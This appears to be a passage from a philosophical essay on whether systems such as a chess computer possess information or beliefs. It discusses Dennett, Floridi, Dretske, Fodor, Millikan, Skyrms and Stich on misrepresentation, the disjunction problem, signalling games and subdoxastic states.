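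On this account the computer in the endgame has the non-natural information that the black rook is on b7, so possessing information can involve error, just as believing can. But Scarantino and Piccinini say that non-natural information needs explaining as much as any other state with content. We can't use it to explain what beliefs are, as Dretske hoped to use natural information, because false representation is a large part of what we wanted to explain. Dennett can accept this, since he said that information is as intentional as belief.

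### Is the dispute only about a word?

In *A Floridian dilemma*, Søe applies the philosopher David Chalmers's test for whether a dispute is verbal, which is to forbid the disputed word and see whether any disagreement is left. Without the word "information", Floridi and his opponents agree that some things have representational content and that only some of this content is true. They disagree only about whether to reserve the word for the true content. Søe concludes that the dispute is verbal.

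She nevertheless sides with Floridi's opponents, because people can mislead by telling the truth. A policeman asks a bank robber, whom he does not recognise, whether he knows where the bank robber is. "He is not far away," the robber answers. This is true, but it suggests that he is not the robber. Søe argues that Floridi must either deny that this is disinformation, which conflicts with most philosophical work on deception, or count it as information merely because it is true. Floridi could perhaps reply that the robber conveys two contents, the true one he states and the false one he suggests, and that only the true one is information. Søe's example does show that a statement can mislead without being false. Dennett's argument, however, concerns falsehood, since the computer went wrong because its record was false.

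If Søe is right that the dispute is verbal, it does not weaken Dennett's argument, since "information or misinformation" covers true and false contents however "information" is used. But the choice of word affects whom his argument can persuade. Some people who say that a computer has information but no beliefs may mean "information" in Dretske's sense, and so may be granting only that the computer's states depend reliably on what happens outside it, which they would also grant of a thermometer. To persuade them, Dennett has to show that we also ascribe false contents to the computer and that our predictions depend on them. An example such as the misplaced rook shows both.

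### A computer full of falsehoods

Dretske thinks computer scientists use "information" loosely because a computer, like a library, could operate in the same way even if everything passing through it were false. If we feed a computer the sentence that Kirchberg is 400 miles due north of Vienna, he says, it will rely on this in further reasoning unless it already has information that conflicts with it. Valid arguments work just as well with false premises. Animals are different, he thinks, because they need to know things.

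Much of what Dretske describes here is also true of belief, though it looks like an objection to Dennett because it suggests that a computer's contents have no real connection with the world. People also treat their beliefs as a secure basis for reasoning, and they reason the same way whether or not those beliefs are true. Dretske writes that if we are interested only in how the brain computes, truth is as dispensable there as it is in a silicon computer. He adds that an animal also has eyes and ears, whose function is to supply the brain with information, and that without this information flawless reasoning would be biologically worthless.

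He distinguishes needing truth to operate from needing it to succeed. Neither a brain nor a chess computer needs true premises to go through its steps, but an animal needs them to find food, and a chess computer needs them to give checkmate. When its record wrongly placed the rook on b7, the computer followed its instructions perfectly and lost a rook. The objection that eating matters to the animal whereas winning does not matter to the computer is about whether the computer has desires, so it does not affect the comparison between information and belief.

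Dretske's claim is also less plausible for a whole game than for a single calculation. Suppose that all ten pieces in the endgame were on the wrong squares in the computer's record. It would calculate as usual, then choose to move a rook from a square where there was no rook, and the operator could not carry out the move. The spectators predicted the blunder by assuming that the computer had nine pieces right and one wrong, and by tracing the one error to a slip of the pen. If every entry were wrong, they would have no reason to take the record as a false account of this game. If the record happened to match the position on the next table, they might reasonably suspect that someone had connected the computer to the wrong board, and that it had true information about another game. A system can be wrong about any one thing it represents, but it may not be able to be wrong about everything and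 still represent the same things. If so, truth matters even to a notion of information that allows falsehood, because we rely on the true contents to identify the false ones.

### The logic of being informed

*The Logic of Being Informed* (Floridi 2006) formalizes the difference between information and belief. Logicians study knowledge and belief by adding an operator, □, to ordinary logic and choosing axioms for it. In a logic of belief, □*p* means that an agent believes that *p*, and in a logic of knowledge it means that the agent knows that *p*. Floridi asks which axioms hold if □*p* means that the agent is informed that *p*, in the sense of holding the information that *p*. His answer is the system KTB, which the table compares with KD45, a common logic of belief, and S5, a common logic of knowledge.

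| Axiom | In words | Belief (KD45) | Being informed (KTB) | Knowledge (S5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(*p* → *q*) → (□*p* → □*q*) | An agent that holds "if *p* then *q*" and holds *p* also holds *q*. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| □*p* → ¬□¬*p* | An agent that holds *p* does not also hold that *p* is false. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| □*p* → *p* | What the agent holds is true. | No | Yes | Yes |
| □*p* → □□*p* | An agent that holds *p* also holds that it holds *p*. | Yes | No | Yes |
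| ¬□*p* → □¬□*p* | An agent that does not hold *p* holds that it does not. | Yes | No | Yes |
| *p* → □¬□¬*p* | If *p* is true, the agent holds that it does not hold that *p* is false. | No | Yes | Yes |

In all three logics, the axiom in the top row implies that an agent holds everything that follows from what it holds. This is an idealisation, but because all three share it, it does not help us tell information from belief.

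The requirement of truth, which is the veridicality thesis written as an axiom, groups being informed with knowing and separates both from believing, as Floridi notes elsewhere. Logics of belief replace it with the weaker requirement in the second row, consistency. A computer that records the black rook on b7, and doesn't also record it somewhere else, meets this weaker requirement. But by Floridi's axiom it can't be informed that the rook is on b7, because the rook is on b8.

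The next two axioms are about introspection. Floridi leaves them out because he thinks holding information, unlike believing, does not require a mind. A computer may hold the information that the London train leaves at 10.30 without holding any information about what it holds. A dog can be informed that a stranger is approaching the house without being informed that it has this information. Omitting these axioms doesn't separate information from belief, because some standard logics of belief omit them too, and Floridi says that animals don't satisfy them even for belief. Dennett's mouse can believe there is cheese on its right without having any beliefs about its beliefs.

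In the endgame, the black rook is not on b7, so the axiom in the bottom row implies that the computer is informed that it is not informed that the rook is on b7. Nothing in the computer's memory corresponds to this, since the mistaken entry looks just like a correct one. Floridi explains that an outside observer draws the conclusion and that the agent need not reflect on anything. But an opponent who ascribed this information to the computer would expect it to hesitate before playing rook to e8, and it will not. So being informed in Floridi's sense is not the relation we ascribe when we predict the computer's moves.

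Formal logic doesn't show that Floridi's notion of information is the right one, either. *The Logic of 'Being Informed' Revisited and Revised*, which goes on to defend KTB, observes that his original case rested entirely on examining axioms one at a time. He supported the truth axiom with his earlier arguments about false information. Logicians who reject those arguments have built systems without that axiom. Misiuna (2012), in *A Modal Logic of Information*, bases hers on K4, a logic that requires neither truth nor consistency. Primiero has developed a logic of becoming informed that keeps information distinct from factual truth.

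Floridi does offer Dennett some support. He distinguishes "holding the information that *p*" from "holding *p* as information". An agent can hold a false *p* as information, he says, because it is free to believe that *p* is information. So he uses the word "believe" to describe a misinformed agent. He also remarks that we can read KD, the simplest of the usual logics of belief, as a logic of holding meaningful data, whether or not they are true. On this reading, possessing information or misinformation obeys the same axioms as believing. But Floridi describes the reading as "free from any mental component", so a sceptic can accept the match and reply that these axioms leave out whatever makes a belief a state of mind.

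## How can a physical state misrepresent?

In the endgame with the misplaced rook, the computer's record is false, although nothing went wrong inside the machine. The record is a pattern of charges in memory, and the operator's mistake produced it by the same physical laws that produce every correct entry. The entry could be false because the programmers meant it to stand for a rook on b7. But the programmers' thoughts can be false too, and if thoughts are physical states of a brain, we can also ask how those states misrepresent.

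### Birds and aeroplanes

In an example from Dretske, a child has learned what birds are, and a certain brain state now occurs when she sees one. She then sees an aeroplane, the same state occurs, and she says "bird". We want to say that she has a false belief. But suppose that birds cause 98 of every 100 occurrences of the state and aeroplanes cause the other two. Given the state, the probability that she is looking at a bird is 0.98, and Dretske's definition of information requires a probability of 1. Only the probability that she is looking at a bird or an aeroplane is 1, so that is the information the state carries, and it is true on all 100 occasions. If a kite could also cause the state, the information would be that she is looking at a bird, an aeroplane or a kite. Under this definition, the state can never carry false information, because the information always includes everything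 that could cause the state.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the logician's term for an "or" statement. It arises for any theory on which a state means whatever reliably causes it. Such theories also have trouble with cases where the cause is present but doesn't produce the state. *Covariance II*, a discussion of Fodor's views, points out that some things that are not cats make people think of cats, and that some cats fail to make people think of cats.

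On a theory of this kind, the entry in the computer's record would mean that the black rook is on b7 *or* the operator has touched b7 by mistake. This disjunction is true in the endgame. But a spectator who ascribed it to the computer could not confidently predict rook to e8, because a player who knew only this would have to weigh the chance of checkmate against the chance of losing a rook. To make the prediction, the spectator has to ascribe the simpler, false content that the black rook is on b7. We still have to explain why that content is the right one to ascribe, apart from its usefulness to the spectator.

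The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes the question of why a state represents anything at all from the question of why it represents one thing rather than another. The disjunction problem mainly concerns the second question. One answer is that a state means whatever would cause it in good conditions. On this view, a state caused by a distant aeroplane can still mean "bird", because only birds would have caused it at close range. Cohen objects that we cannot say which conditions are good until we know what the state means. For example, looking through a microscope is a good way to check for a single-celled animal but not for an aardvark.

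### Learning

Dretske's first answer, in his 1981 book, starts from maps. Blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place, even if a careless map-maker has put it where there is only sand. It has this meaning because map-makers use blue ink to carry information about water, though a particular patch can fail to do so. Nobody assigns such roles to states of a child's brain, but Dretske suggests that learning does something similar. A teacher shows the child birds and other things, and corrects her until some state of her brain responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. Every later occurrence of that state means that the thing is a bird, including the one that the aeroplane causes.

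On this account, a state can be in error only after the learning is over, and Fodor asked what marks that point. His more serious objection was that an aeroplane flying past during the lessons would have caused the same state. So even during the lessons, the state carried only the information that there was a bird or an aeroplane, and the teacher happened not to show the child any aeroplanes.

A defender of Dretske can reply that if the teacher had shown the child an aeroplane, he would have corrected her, and she would have ended up with a state that responded only to birds. This seems a fair answer in the child's case, but it relies on a teacher who already knows what birds are and wants her to know it, so it explains the content of her state by the content of his. It also doesn't cover animals that learn alone, or states that may have content without any learning.

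### Functions

In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske used functions to explain how a state can misrepresent. When a short circuit rings a doorbell, the ring does not indicate that anyone has pressed the button. We still take it to mean that somebody has, because, as Feser (2010) explains, the bell's function is to indicate this. Dretske called this functional meaning, in contrast to natural meaning, which cannot be false. The bell has its function only because of what people want from it, so he looked for functions that do not depend on anyone's purposes. He thought biological needs might supply them.

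His example was a marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets line it up with the Earth's magnetic field so that it swims downwards, away from the oxygen-rich water near the surface, which is poisonous to it. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may swim upwards and die. We could say that the function of its magnets is to indicate where the oxygen-free water is, and that the bar magnet made them misrepresent this. But we could also say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In that case they indicated it correctly, and the bacterium died because the field no longer pointed towards oxygen-free water.

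Dretske did not want to exaggerate what the bacterium's magnets were for, so he looked for more complex cases. Suppose an animal can recognise a predator by its shape or its smell, and can also learn new signs of the predator, such as a sound. At any time, the animal's internal alarm state indicates only that one of these signs is present. The list of signs changes as the animal learns, but the predator stays the same, so Dretske concluded that the state has the function of indicating the predator. Slater argues that this appeal to learning and to an unchanging natural meaning does not show that misrepresentation is possible. One difficulty is that the much longer list of all the signs the animal could ever learn also stays the same.

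In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske explained how a state could acquire a function within an animal's lifetime. The philosopher Stephen Stich summarises the account using an internal state C, a movement M and a condition F. At first C merely indicates F. Through conditioning, C comes to cause M *because* it indicates F. From then on C has the function of indicating F. For Dretske, C therefore represents F, and because it now helps control behaviour, it is a belief or at least something close to one.

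Suppose a young bird eats a poisonous butterfly and gets sick. The brain state that indicates butterflies of that kind then starts making the bird turn away from them. If a harmless butterfly with the same markings later causes that state, the bird misrepresents it as poisonous and misses a meal. The bird learned to avoid these butterflies by getting sick, so it did not need a teacher who knew anything about them.

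Dennett objected that natural selection does over many generations what conditioning does in one life, so Dretske has no reason to credit only learned states with content. A newly hatched cuckoo has learned nothing, yet it rolls the other eggs out of the nest, and the obvious point of this behaviour is to remove competitors for food. Dretske replied that there are no innate beliefs, because we ascribe beliefs and desires to explain behaviour that an individual has acquired. He could add that the point of rolling out the eggs explains why cuckoos evolved to do it, but that nothing in this chick's own life made its behaviour depend on what its internal states indicate. This is a reasonable way to separate beliefs from instincts, but it means accepting that a state can have a function, and so can go wrong, without being a belief.

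### What the user needs

The philosopher Ruth Millikan looks at what happens after a signal arrives. A "producer" makes the signal and a "consumer" responds to it. *Teleosemantics* explains this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which run into the trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each response helps the monkeys survive in particular circumstances, when there is a leopard, an eagle or a snake, and the call means that those circumstances exist. If a monkey gives the leopard call because a bush moved, the call is false, since running into the trees was of no use.

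On this view, a signal can be wrong most of the time. The snake call would still mean that there is a snake if nine out of ten such calls were false alarms, provided that the correct calls explain why monkeys respond to it as they do. The view also makes the bacterium easier to interpret. The mechanism that makes it swim responds to the magnets, and swimming helps it only if they point to oxygen-free water, so the magnets represent the direction of oxygen-free water.

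The standard objection uses the example of a frog that snaps at small dark moving things. In its pond these are nearly always flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet. Fodor argued that we cannot tell from natural selection whether the state that makes the frog snap means "fly", "small dark thing" or "fly or pellet". If all the small dark things around the frog's ancestors were flies, a frog that snapped at flies did exactly as well as one that snapped at small dark things.

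A follower of Millikan can reply that these descriptions do not explain the frogs' success equally well. Snapping helped the frogs because what they swallowed was nourishing, not because it was dark or small. So the state means something like "food here", and a frog that swallows a pellet is mistaken. This excludes pellets but does not decide between food and flies, and English may have no word for exactly what the frog represents. In the chess computer, however, programmers set the goal, which is checkmate. The consumer is the part of the program that chooses moves, and its choice of rook to e8 serves that goal only if the black rook is where the record places it, so the record means that the black rook is on b7.

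### Errors that depend on successes

Fodor distrusted stories about what evolution had selected states for, so he tried to explain error without them. He noticed that making a mistake depends on being able to get things right. Aeroplanes cause the child's state only because they look to her like birds. They would not cause it if birds did not, but birds would still cause it if she learned to recognise aeroplanes and they no longer did. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. On his account, a state means the one thing whose power to cause it does not depend on that of the others, so the child's state means "bird".

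Cohen sets out the conditions for a symbol to mean a certain property. It must be a law that things with the property cause the symbol, and some of them must actually have done so. If anything else causes the symbol, that connection must depend on the first, but not the other way round. The laws hold only when other things are equal, so they aren't broken when a bird goes unnoticed in the dark and doesn't cause the symbol. How the symbol was learned doesn't matter either. Someone who learned about aardvarks entirely from pictures can still have a symbol that means aardvarks, because the meaning is determined by which connection now depends on the other.

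The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that Fodor had the order of explanation backwards. Aeroplanes cause the child's state because she mistakes them for birds, and she can do that only if the state already means "bird". The dependence would then result from the meaning and could not explain it. Fodor sometimes suggests that the dependence between the laws is basic and needs no further explanation. He also says that he is describing only one way a state could have content. Cohen observes that this makes Fodor's theory very hard to test against examples, because we have no independent way to find out which connection depends on which.

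The misplaced rook suggests a further difficulty for Fodor. A rook on b7 causes the entry in the computer's record only by leading the operator to touch b7 with his pen. If touching b7 did not cause the entry, the rook would not cause it either. But touching b7 would still cause the entry even if operators always touched the wrong square when a rook was on b7. By Fodor's conditions, the entry therefore means that someone touched b7, and someone did, so the entry is true. Fodor can answer that people are different because they have many routes to the same thought. The child can recognise a bird by its shape, its song or what her father tells her, so her state does not depend on any one of these, whereas the computer's entry depends entirely on the pen.

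Philosophers still disagree about how far any of these theories succeeded. In the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosopher recalls three people connected with Rutgers, Fodor's university, telling him that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem and that people there took this for granted. He had been more optimistic about the progress made.

### The coin detector

Dennett thinks these philosophers were looking for something that does not exist. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he describes an American drinks machine with a device for detecting quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a state Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. A worthless disc of the right size and weight can also put the device into Q, and then we say the device has made a mistake. But the device responds to anything with a certain weight,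 thickness, diameter and material. Only the intentions of the people who built and use it make it a detector of quarters rather than of both quarters and discs.

Now someone moves the device to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984 Panama issued quarter-balboas, which American mints struck from the same metal as US quarters. Ordinary vending machines could not distinguish the two coins. If a drinks company in Panama chooses the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, the state that used to mean "US quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and entering that state in response to a US quarter would be an error. The meaning changes without any change inside the device. Dennett says that if the device had arrived in Panama by accident and nobody had yet chosen it for this job, its first response to a quarter-balboa would not have meant anything.

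Fodor, Dretske and the philosopher John Searle could all accept this, because they think a machine has only derived intentionality, meaning that its states have content only because its makers or users interpret them. They think people are different. Suppose someone takes Jones, without his knowledge, to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to another species, and he sees one. These philosophers think there is a fact about whether he wrongly believes it is a horse or correctly believes it is one of the local animals, even if nobody can discover which.

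Dennett argues that our own content is derived too. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry and protect her body. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots, and it may form plans she never foresaw. If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, then the robot's is derived, however clever it is. The biologist Richard Dawkins describes our bodies as machines that evolved because they preserved our genes. By the same reasoning, our intentionality should also be derived, from natural selection rather than from a drinks company.

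There is no record of what traits were selected for. Many animals have cells that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. Such patterns were rare in nature, except when another animal was facing the viewer. So we could say the cells indicate symmetry, another animal looking at the viewer, or a possible predator. Dennett thinks that when several such interpretations fit equally well, no deeper fact makes one of them correct. He draws the same conclusion about Jones.

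Dennett's opponents can agree that natural selection gave our states their functions and still hold that the history of selection settles what those functions are, whether or not we can find out. They can also question whether the content of our thoughts is "derived". A shopping list gets its content from the thoughts of the shopper who wrote it, but Dennett says that natural selection represents nothing. If our thoughts have content without getting it from anything else that has content, that sounds like what his opponents meant by original intentionality.

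The device in Dennett's example can still make errors. Whether its state means "US quarter" or "quarter-balboa", it is wrong to accept a worthless disc. Similarly, if someone deliberately connected a chess computer to the next table, its record would be about another game but could still contain errors. And if Dennett is right that the content of human mental states depends on a history of selection and use, we cannot deny that the computer has beliefs merely because the content of its states depends on programmers.

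### False alarms

Philosophers can also study error in simple mathematical models. In 1969 David Lewis described a game with a sender, who can see the state of the world but cannot act on it, and a receiver, who can act but sees only the sender's signals. Both gain if the receiver's action suits the state of the world. Lewis assumed that the players were rational. Skyrms dropped that assumption in *Signals* (2008; published as a book in 2010). In one of his models, each player decides what to do by drawing a coloured ball from an urn, and adds another ball of that colour after each success. In the simplest version, with two equally likely states, two signals and two actions, the players are certain to develop a working code in the long run, even though the signals mean nothing at the start.

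For Skyrms, a signal carries information about a state of the world if it changes the probability of that state. Suppose that danger and safety are equally likely, and that an animal gives an alarm in 90% of dangerous situations and 20% of safe ones. In 100 situations we would expect 45 true alarms and 10 false ones, so the probability of danger, given the alarm, is 45/55, or about 0.82. Skyrms represents the content of a signal by a list with an entry for each state, which is the logarithm to base 2 of the new probability divided by the old one:

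| Signal | Probability of danger | Entry for danger | Entry for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.82 | +0.71 | −1.46 |
| Silence | 0.11 | −2.17 | +0.83 |

The amount of information in a signal is the average of its entries, weighted by the new probabilities. For the alarm, this is about 0.32 bits. In *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Godfrey-Smith (2012) says that for Skyrms, a signal contains misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of another. Each of the 10 false alarms therefore contains misinformation, because it raises the probability of danger from 0.5 to 0.82 when there is none. Silence also contains misinformation in the five dangerous situations in which the animal fails to call.

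This definition is clear and does not mention minds, but it classes some true messages as misinformation. One of Skyrms's games has three equally likely states. The sender gives the same signal in states 1 and 2 because the receiver's response to it suits the sender better than what the receiver would do if she knew the state. When state 1 is actual, the signal raises the probability of state 2 from a third to a half, and Skyrms says that the sender is deceiving the receiver. Godfrey-Smith disagrees. He thinks the signal means only that the state is 1 or 2, which is true, and that the sender has withheld which of the two it is.

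False alarms raise a more basic problem, as in the earlier case of children ringing the doorbell and running away. If the alarm means that danger now has a probability of 0.82, it is as accurate when there is no danger as when there is. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes a signal that occurs with dogs four times out of five and with trees the rest of the time. The signal might mean "dog" and be false a fifth of the time, or it might mean "probably a dog, possibly a tree" and never be false. The post concludes that the second reading seems to fit the model better. This is the disjunction problem with probabilities in place of the "or".

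Skyrms does allow a signal to have content that we can put in a that-clause, but only when the signal reduces the probability of some state to zero. The alarm does not do this, because it leaves an 18% chance of safety. If a signal did rule out a state, the sender would never give it in that state, so its content could not be false. To make false content possible, the philosopher Jonathan Birch looks at the information the signal would carry at the nearest stable arrangement in which each state has its own signal. In this case, the animal would call whenever there was danger and never otherwise. The alarm would then carry the information that there is danger, so on his proposal this is its content now, and an alarm given when there is no danger is false. Birch admits that this would be difficult to apply to real animals.

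Godfrey-Smith suggests treating the probabilities as the signal's content and measuring their distance from the truth, which is −log₂ of the probability the signal gives the actual state. A true alarm is 0.29 bits from the truth and a false one 2.46, whereas someone who heard no signal and gave each state a probability of 0.5 would be 1 bit away. This measures how misleading a false alarm is, but even a true alarm counts as slightly inaccurate. The measure also grades only the accuracy of estimates, which does not show that a signal has represented something as being so.

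For that, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, define a signal's functional content by asking which states of the world explain why sender and receiver keep using the signal as they do. Suppose the caller and the hearer each get 10 points if the hearer flees from danger and 0 if it stays. In safety, each gets 10 if the hearer stays and 8 if it flees, since fleeing interrupts a meal. Without signals, the hearer's best policy would be always to flee, which earns an average of 9. Fleeing at an alarm earns more than that when there is danger (10), but less when there is none (8). So the alarm stays in use only because of the dangerous situations, and its functional content is that there is danger. Each of the 10 false alarms is therefore false in the ordinary sense.

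On this account, we need to know more than how often a signal occurs with each state. Shea and colleagues point out that if hearers always did the worst possible thing, the alarm would carry as much information in Skyrms's sense but have no functional content, because nothing would sustain the system. Godfrey-Smith draws a similar distinction to explain deception. A male vervet sometimes gives a false alarm to keep a rival away. This works only because most alarms are worth heeding, and if false alarms became common, the monkeys would stop responding. The sender who gave one signal for states 1 and 2 was not exploiting anything in this way, because that was the signal's normal use.

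### Genetic information

Philosophers of biology have found the same two notions of information in the claim that genes contain information about an organism's traits. In *Sex and Death* (1999), Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths distinguished causal from intentional information. A gene carries causal information about a trait if the trait varies with the gene while other conditions stay the same. But we can also hold the genes fixed and vary the conditions. The temperature of a crocodile's nest affects whether the eggs hatch as males or females, so the temperature carries causal information about the sex of the young. Carrying causal information therefore doesn't make genes a plan for the organism any more than it makes the nest's temperature one.

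People who think that genes really are a plan for building an organism need genes to carry intentional information, which can misrepresent. The biologist John Maynard Smith argued in 2000 that genes do carry it, because natural selection favoured them for what they lead cells to build. The drug thalidomide shows how intentional information differs from causal information. Around 1960, thousands of women who had taken the drug in pregnancy gave birth to babies with shortened limbs. If we treat the drug as one of the fixed conditions, the babies' genes carried the causal information that their limbs would be short. In the intentional sense, the genes were still instructions for limbs of normal length, which the drug kept the cells from carrying out.

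However, an instruction that nobody carries out is not a false statement, so this kind of error is more like an unfulfilled desire than a mistaken belief. Some simple signals may be both instructions and descriptions. Millikan thinks that a vervet's leopard call means both that there is a leopard and that the others should run.

Biochemists attribute errors even to single molecules. They say that one enzyme involved in building proteins corrects its own mistakes when it picks up the wrong amino acid, and that it ends up with the wrong one only about once in 3,000 times. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg objected that such reports lack the logical marks of intentionality. The enzyme does not recognise the wrong amino acid *as* an error, so we can replace "error" with any other description of the same molecule and the report will still be true. Dennett agreed about the enzyme but thought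 that substitution fails when we explain why the correcting mechanism evolved. It evolved because it removed errors, and we would lose that explanation if we described the same molecules another way.

Yet a mechanism can have a function without representing anything. A heart evolved to pump blood, and a heart that stops has failed, but it has not misrepresented the state of the body. The philosopher David Papineau doubts whether we should apply the language of representation to simple biological systems such as "chemical messengers". He thinks the case for applying it to people depends on specific features of how beliefs and desires work together, and that its use is debatable where those features are missing. The chess computer is more like people than genes are in one such respect, because its move depends on both its goal and its record.

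## When does a system possess information rather than merely store it?

A chess diagram on paper can show the black rook on b7, as the computer's record does, but it has no effect until somebody reads it. Dennett illustrates this difference with an Arabian sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. We might say that the sheik possesses the information in it, but this sense is too weak to describe the chess computer, which uses its information to choose a move. Dennett calls the stronger relation epistemic possession.

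### What the sheik lacks

Suppose the sheik wants to send a ship through a canal, and a misprint in his copy of the encyclopaedia overstates the canal's depth by three metres. The misprint has no effect on which ship he sends. By contrast, if someone had corrected b7 to b8 in the computer's record, the computer would not have played rook to e8.

To possess information epistemically, a system has to do what would make sense, given its goals, if the content were true. The computer's choice of rook to e8 meets this condition. It isn't enough for behaviour to depend on the thing that stores the information. If the sheik picks the heaviest volume to prop open a door, his choice depends on how much the editors wrote about subjects in that part of the alphabet, but not on whether what they wrote is true.

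An English dictionary would only add to what the sheik stores, unless he could use it. Dennett makes a similar point about logic. His mouse believes that there is a cat to the left, and that if there is a cat to the left, it had better not go left. To conclude that it had better not go left, the mouse must follow the rule that lets it infer *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". We could replace this rule with a further belief, that *q* follows from those two premises, but the mouse would then need another rule to apply that belief. Dennett takes this argument from Lewis Carroll and concludes that we cannot turn all of a system's rules into beliefs, so at some point the system must use what it has stored.

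A system may therefore use some information that is not among its entries. A chess program, for example, has to take into account that rooks move in straight lines. A programmer could store this as a sentence for the program to consult, but would more likely build it into the routine that lists the legal moves. According to Dennett, we can treat such information as either a rule or a belief without changing our predictions.

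### Whose information is it?

Dennett set a stricter standard in his earlier book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), where he reserved the term "intelligent storage" for information that is for the system itself and not merely for its makers or users. He argued that a system must have needs to have a use for information. The test is whether its behaviour is appropriate to those needs, given the circumstances in which it received the information and those in which it acts.

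The sheik's encyclopaedia fails this test because only its readers need the information in it. Dennett later imagined an automated encyclopaedia, with all the articles stored in a computer and an index that answers questions. Unlike the printed volumes, this machine can find the right article when someone asks about canals. But it has no ships to send through a canal, so it can use the canal's depth only to answer questions. Whether it uses the depth for itself depends on whether we count answering correctly as something it needs to do, or only as something its users need from it.

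The same question arises for the chess computer, which does not need checkmate the way a mouse needs food. On a strict reading of the 1969 test, the computer's record serves its programmers and not the computer. The 1971 paper requires only that the computer have goals, regardless of where they came from. This makes the small step much easier, since a programmer can give almost any machine a goal.

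*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) gives one reason to accept the weaker requirement. Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who largely shared Dennett's approach, objected to Dennett's later claim that we can identify an animal's beliefs only through what evolution designed it to do. People ascribed beliefs to animals for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution. Bennett argued that an animal's beliefs depend on how it behaves, and would behave, in different environments, not on how it came to behave that way. If he is right, the chess computer's origin does not disqualify it from having beliefs, though this leaves open whether a system without needs can want anything.

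### Using a position without believing it

A chess program chooses a move by trying out possible moves in its memory. In the endgame with the misplaced rook, it sets up the position with the white rook on e8, checks whether Black has a legal reply, and finds none. During this check, its memory contains an entry that places the white rook on e8, and its choice depends on that entry. But we would not say that the computer has the information that the white rook is on e8. The rook is still on e1, and the computer's record of the game places it there.

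A system can use a content in choosing what to do without treating it as true, as people do when they suppose something for the sake of argument. The program starts each calculation from its record of the current position and changes that record only when one of the players moves, whereas it creates and discards trial positions as the calculation requires. Epistemic possession must include this difference, or it would be no closer to belief than to imagination.

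A person can also receive information and understand it without accepting it. In an example from Dretske, an expert tells him the half-life of radium, but Dretske does not realise the man is an expert and does not believe him. Similarly, if the sheik learned English but took the *Britannica* for a novel, he could tell you the depth it gives for the canal and still not rely on that figure when choosing a ship.

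### Information that guides us without being believed

A more serious problem for the small step is that our brains seem to use a great deal of information, and treat it as true, without our believing it. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) called the states that carry such information subdoxastic, from the Greek word for belief. They help produce our beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

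One of his examples comes from Bela Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz showed each eye a copy of a random pattern of black and white dots in a grid of 100 by 100 cells. When the copies were identical, people saw no depth. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, they saw that section in front of the rest or behind it, depending on whether he had moved it towards the nose or towards the ear. They could not explain why it looked nearer or further away. Something in the visual system must have measured how far apart the matching dots were in the two eyes and used the result, but the people had no beliefs about this distance.

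Grammar is another case. After hearing a few examples, people with no training can sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones quite consistently. Even if they can do this because their brains store the rules of their language, they cannot state those rules, and linguists have to work hard to discover them.

Stich thinks two features of beliefs explain why we do not count these states as beliefs. One is that people have access to their beliefs. A normal, cooperative adult can generally tell you what she believes if you ask her about it, and she can also become conscious of it. Stich allows for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis by supposing that some mechanism blocks the usual access to them. But he thinks we would resist the idea of a whole class of beliefs that are by nature closed to consciousness.

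The other feature is what he calls inferential integration. Given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help lead to almost any other. Suppose a linguist believes a certain rule of grammar, and also believes that if this is a rule, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is only stored in her brain for understanding speech, she will not draw that conclusion, even if she has the same belief about what the rule would mean for Chomsky. The stored rule does little beyond helping her to understand sentences and judge whether they are grammatical.

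A case between belief and the other examples shows why Stich needs both features. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. They found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but could not say what was different. At least some of them might have noticed the pupils if he had asked about them, so the information does not seem closed to consciousness. Stich suggests that the question would have led them to form a new belief, whereas being asked for your mother's maiden name reminds you of one you already have. Before any such question, the information was too isolated to be a belief. A man who believed that the woman's earlobes were larger in the retouched photograph would not have used the information about her pupils to conclude that several of her features were larger.

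### Is every premise a belief?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman applied the concept of belief much more widely. He held that perception involves inference from the earliest stages, because the brain uses cues such as texture and overlap to work out how far away things are. He added that there is some reason to say we believe the stimulation of the retina, since the brain uses it as we use beliefs in inference.

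Stich replies that even if perception involves inference, we can give up the assumption that only beliefs can serve as premises. He also asks what the content of these beliefs would be. Most people know nothing about their retinas, so it seems wrong to say they believe their retinas are being stimulated in a certain way. Harman agrees, and suggests that the content of the stimulation might be impossible to put into words. Stich thinks this concedes that such states differ from beliefs. If we stop insisting that they are beliefs, we can express their contents in ordinary sentences, such as "one dot is further towards the nose than another."

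Stich acknowledges that some of this disagreement is about how to use the word "belief". But he points out that if the boundary between the two kinds of state matters in psychology, someone who followed Harman would need a new word for the states we now call beliefs.

Subdoxastic states are difficult for Dennett because they have much of what his argument relies on. They have content, and the visual system uses it as a description of the world. That content can even be false, as when an experimenter uses two flat patterns to make people see depth. If possessing information in this sense were enough for belief, states deep inside the visual system would be beliefs, and Harman would be right about them.

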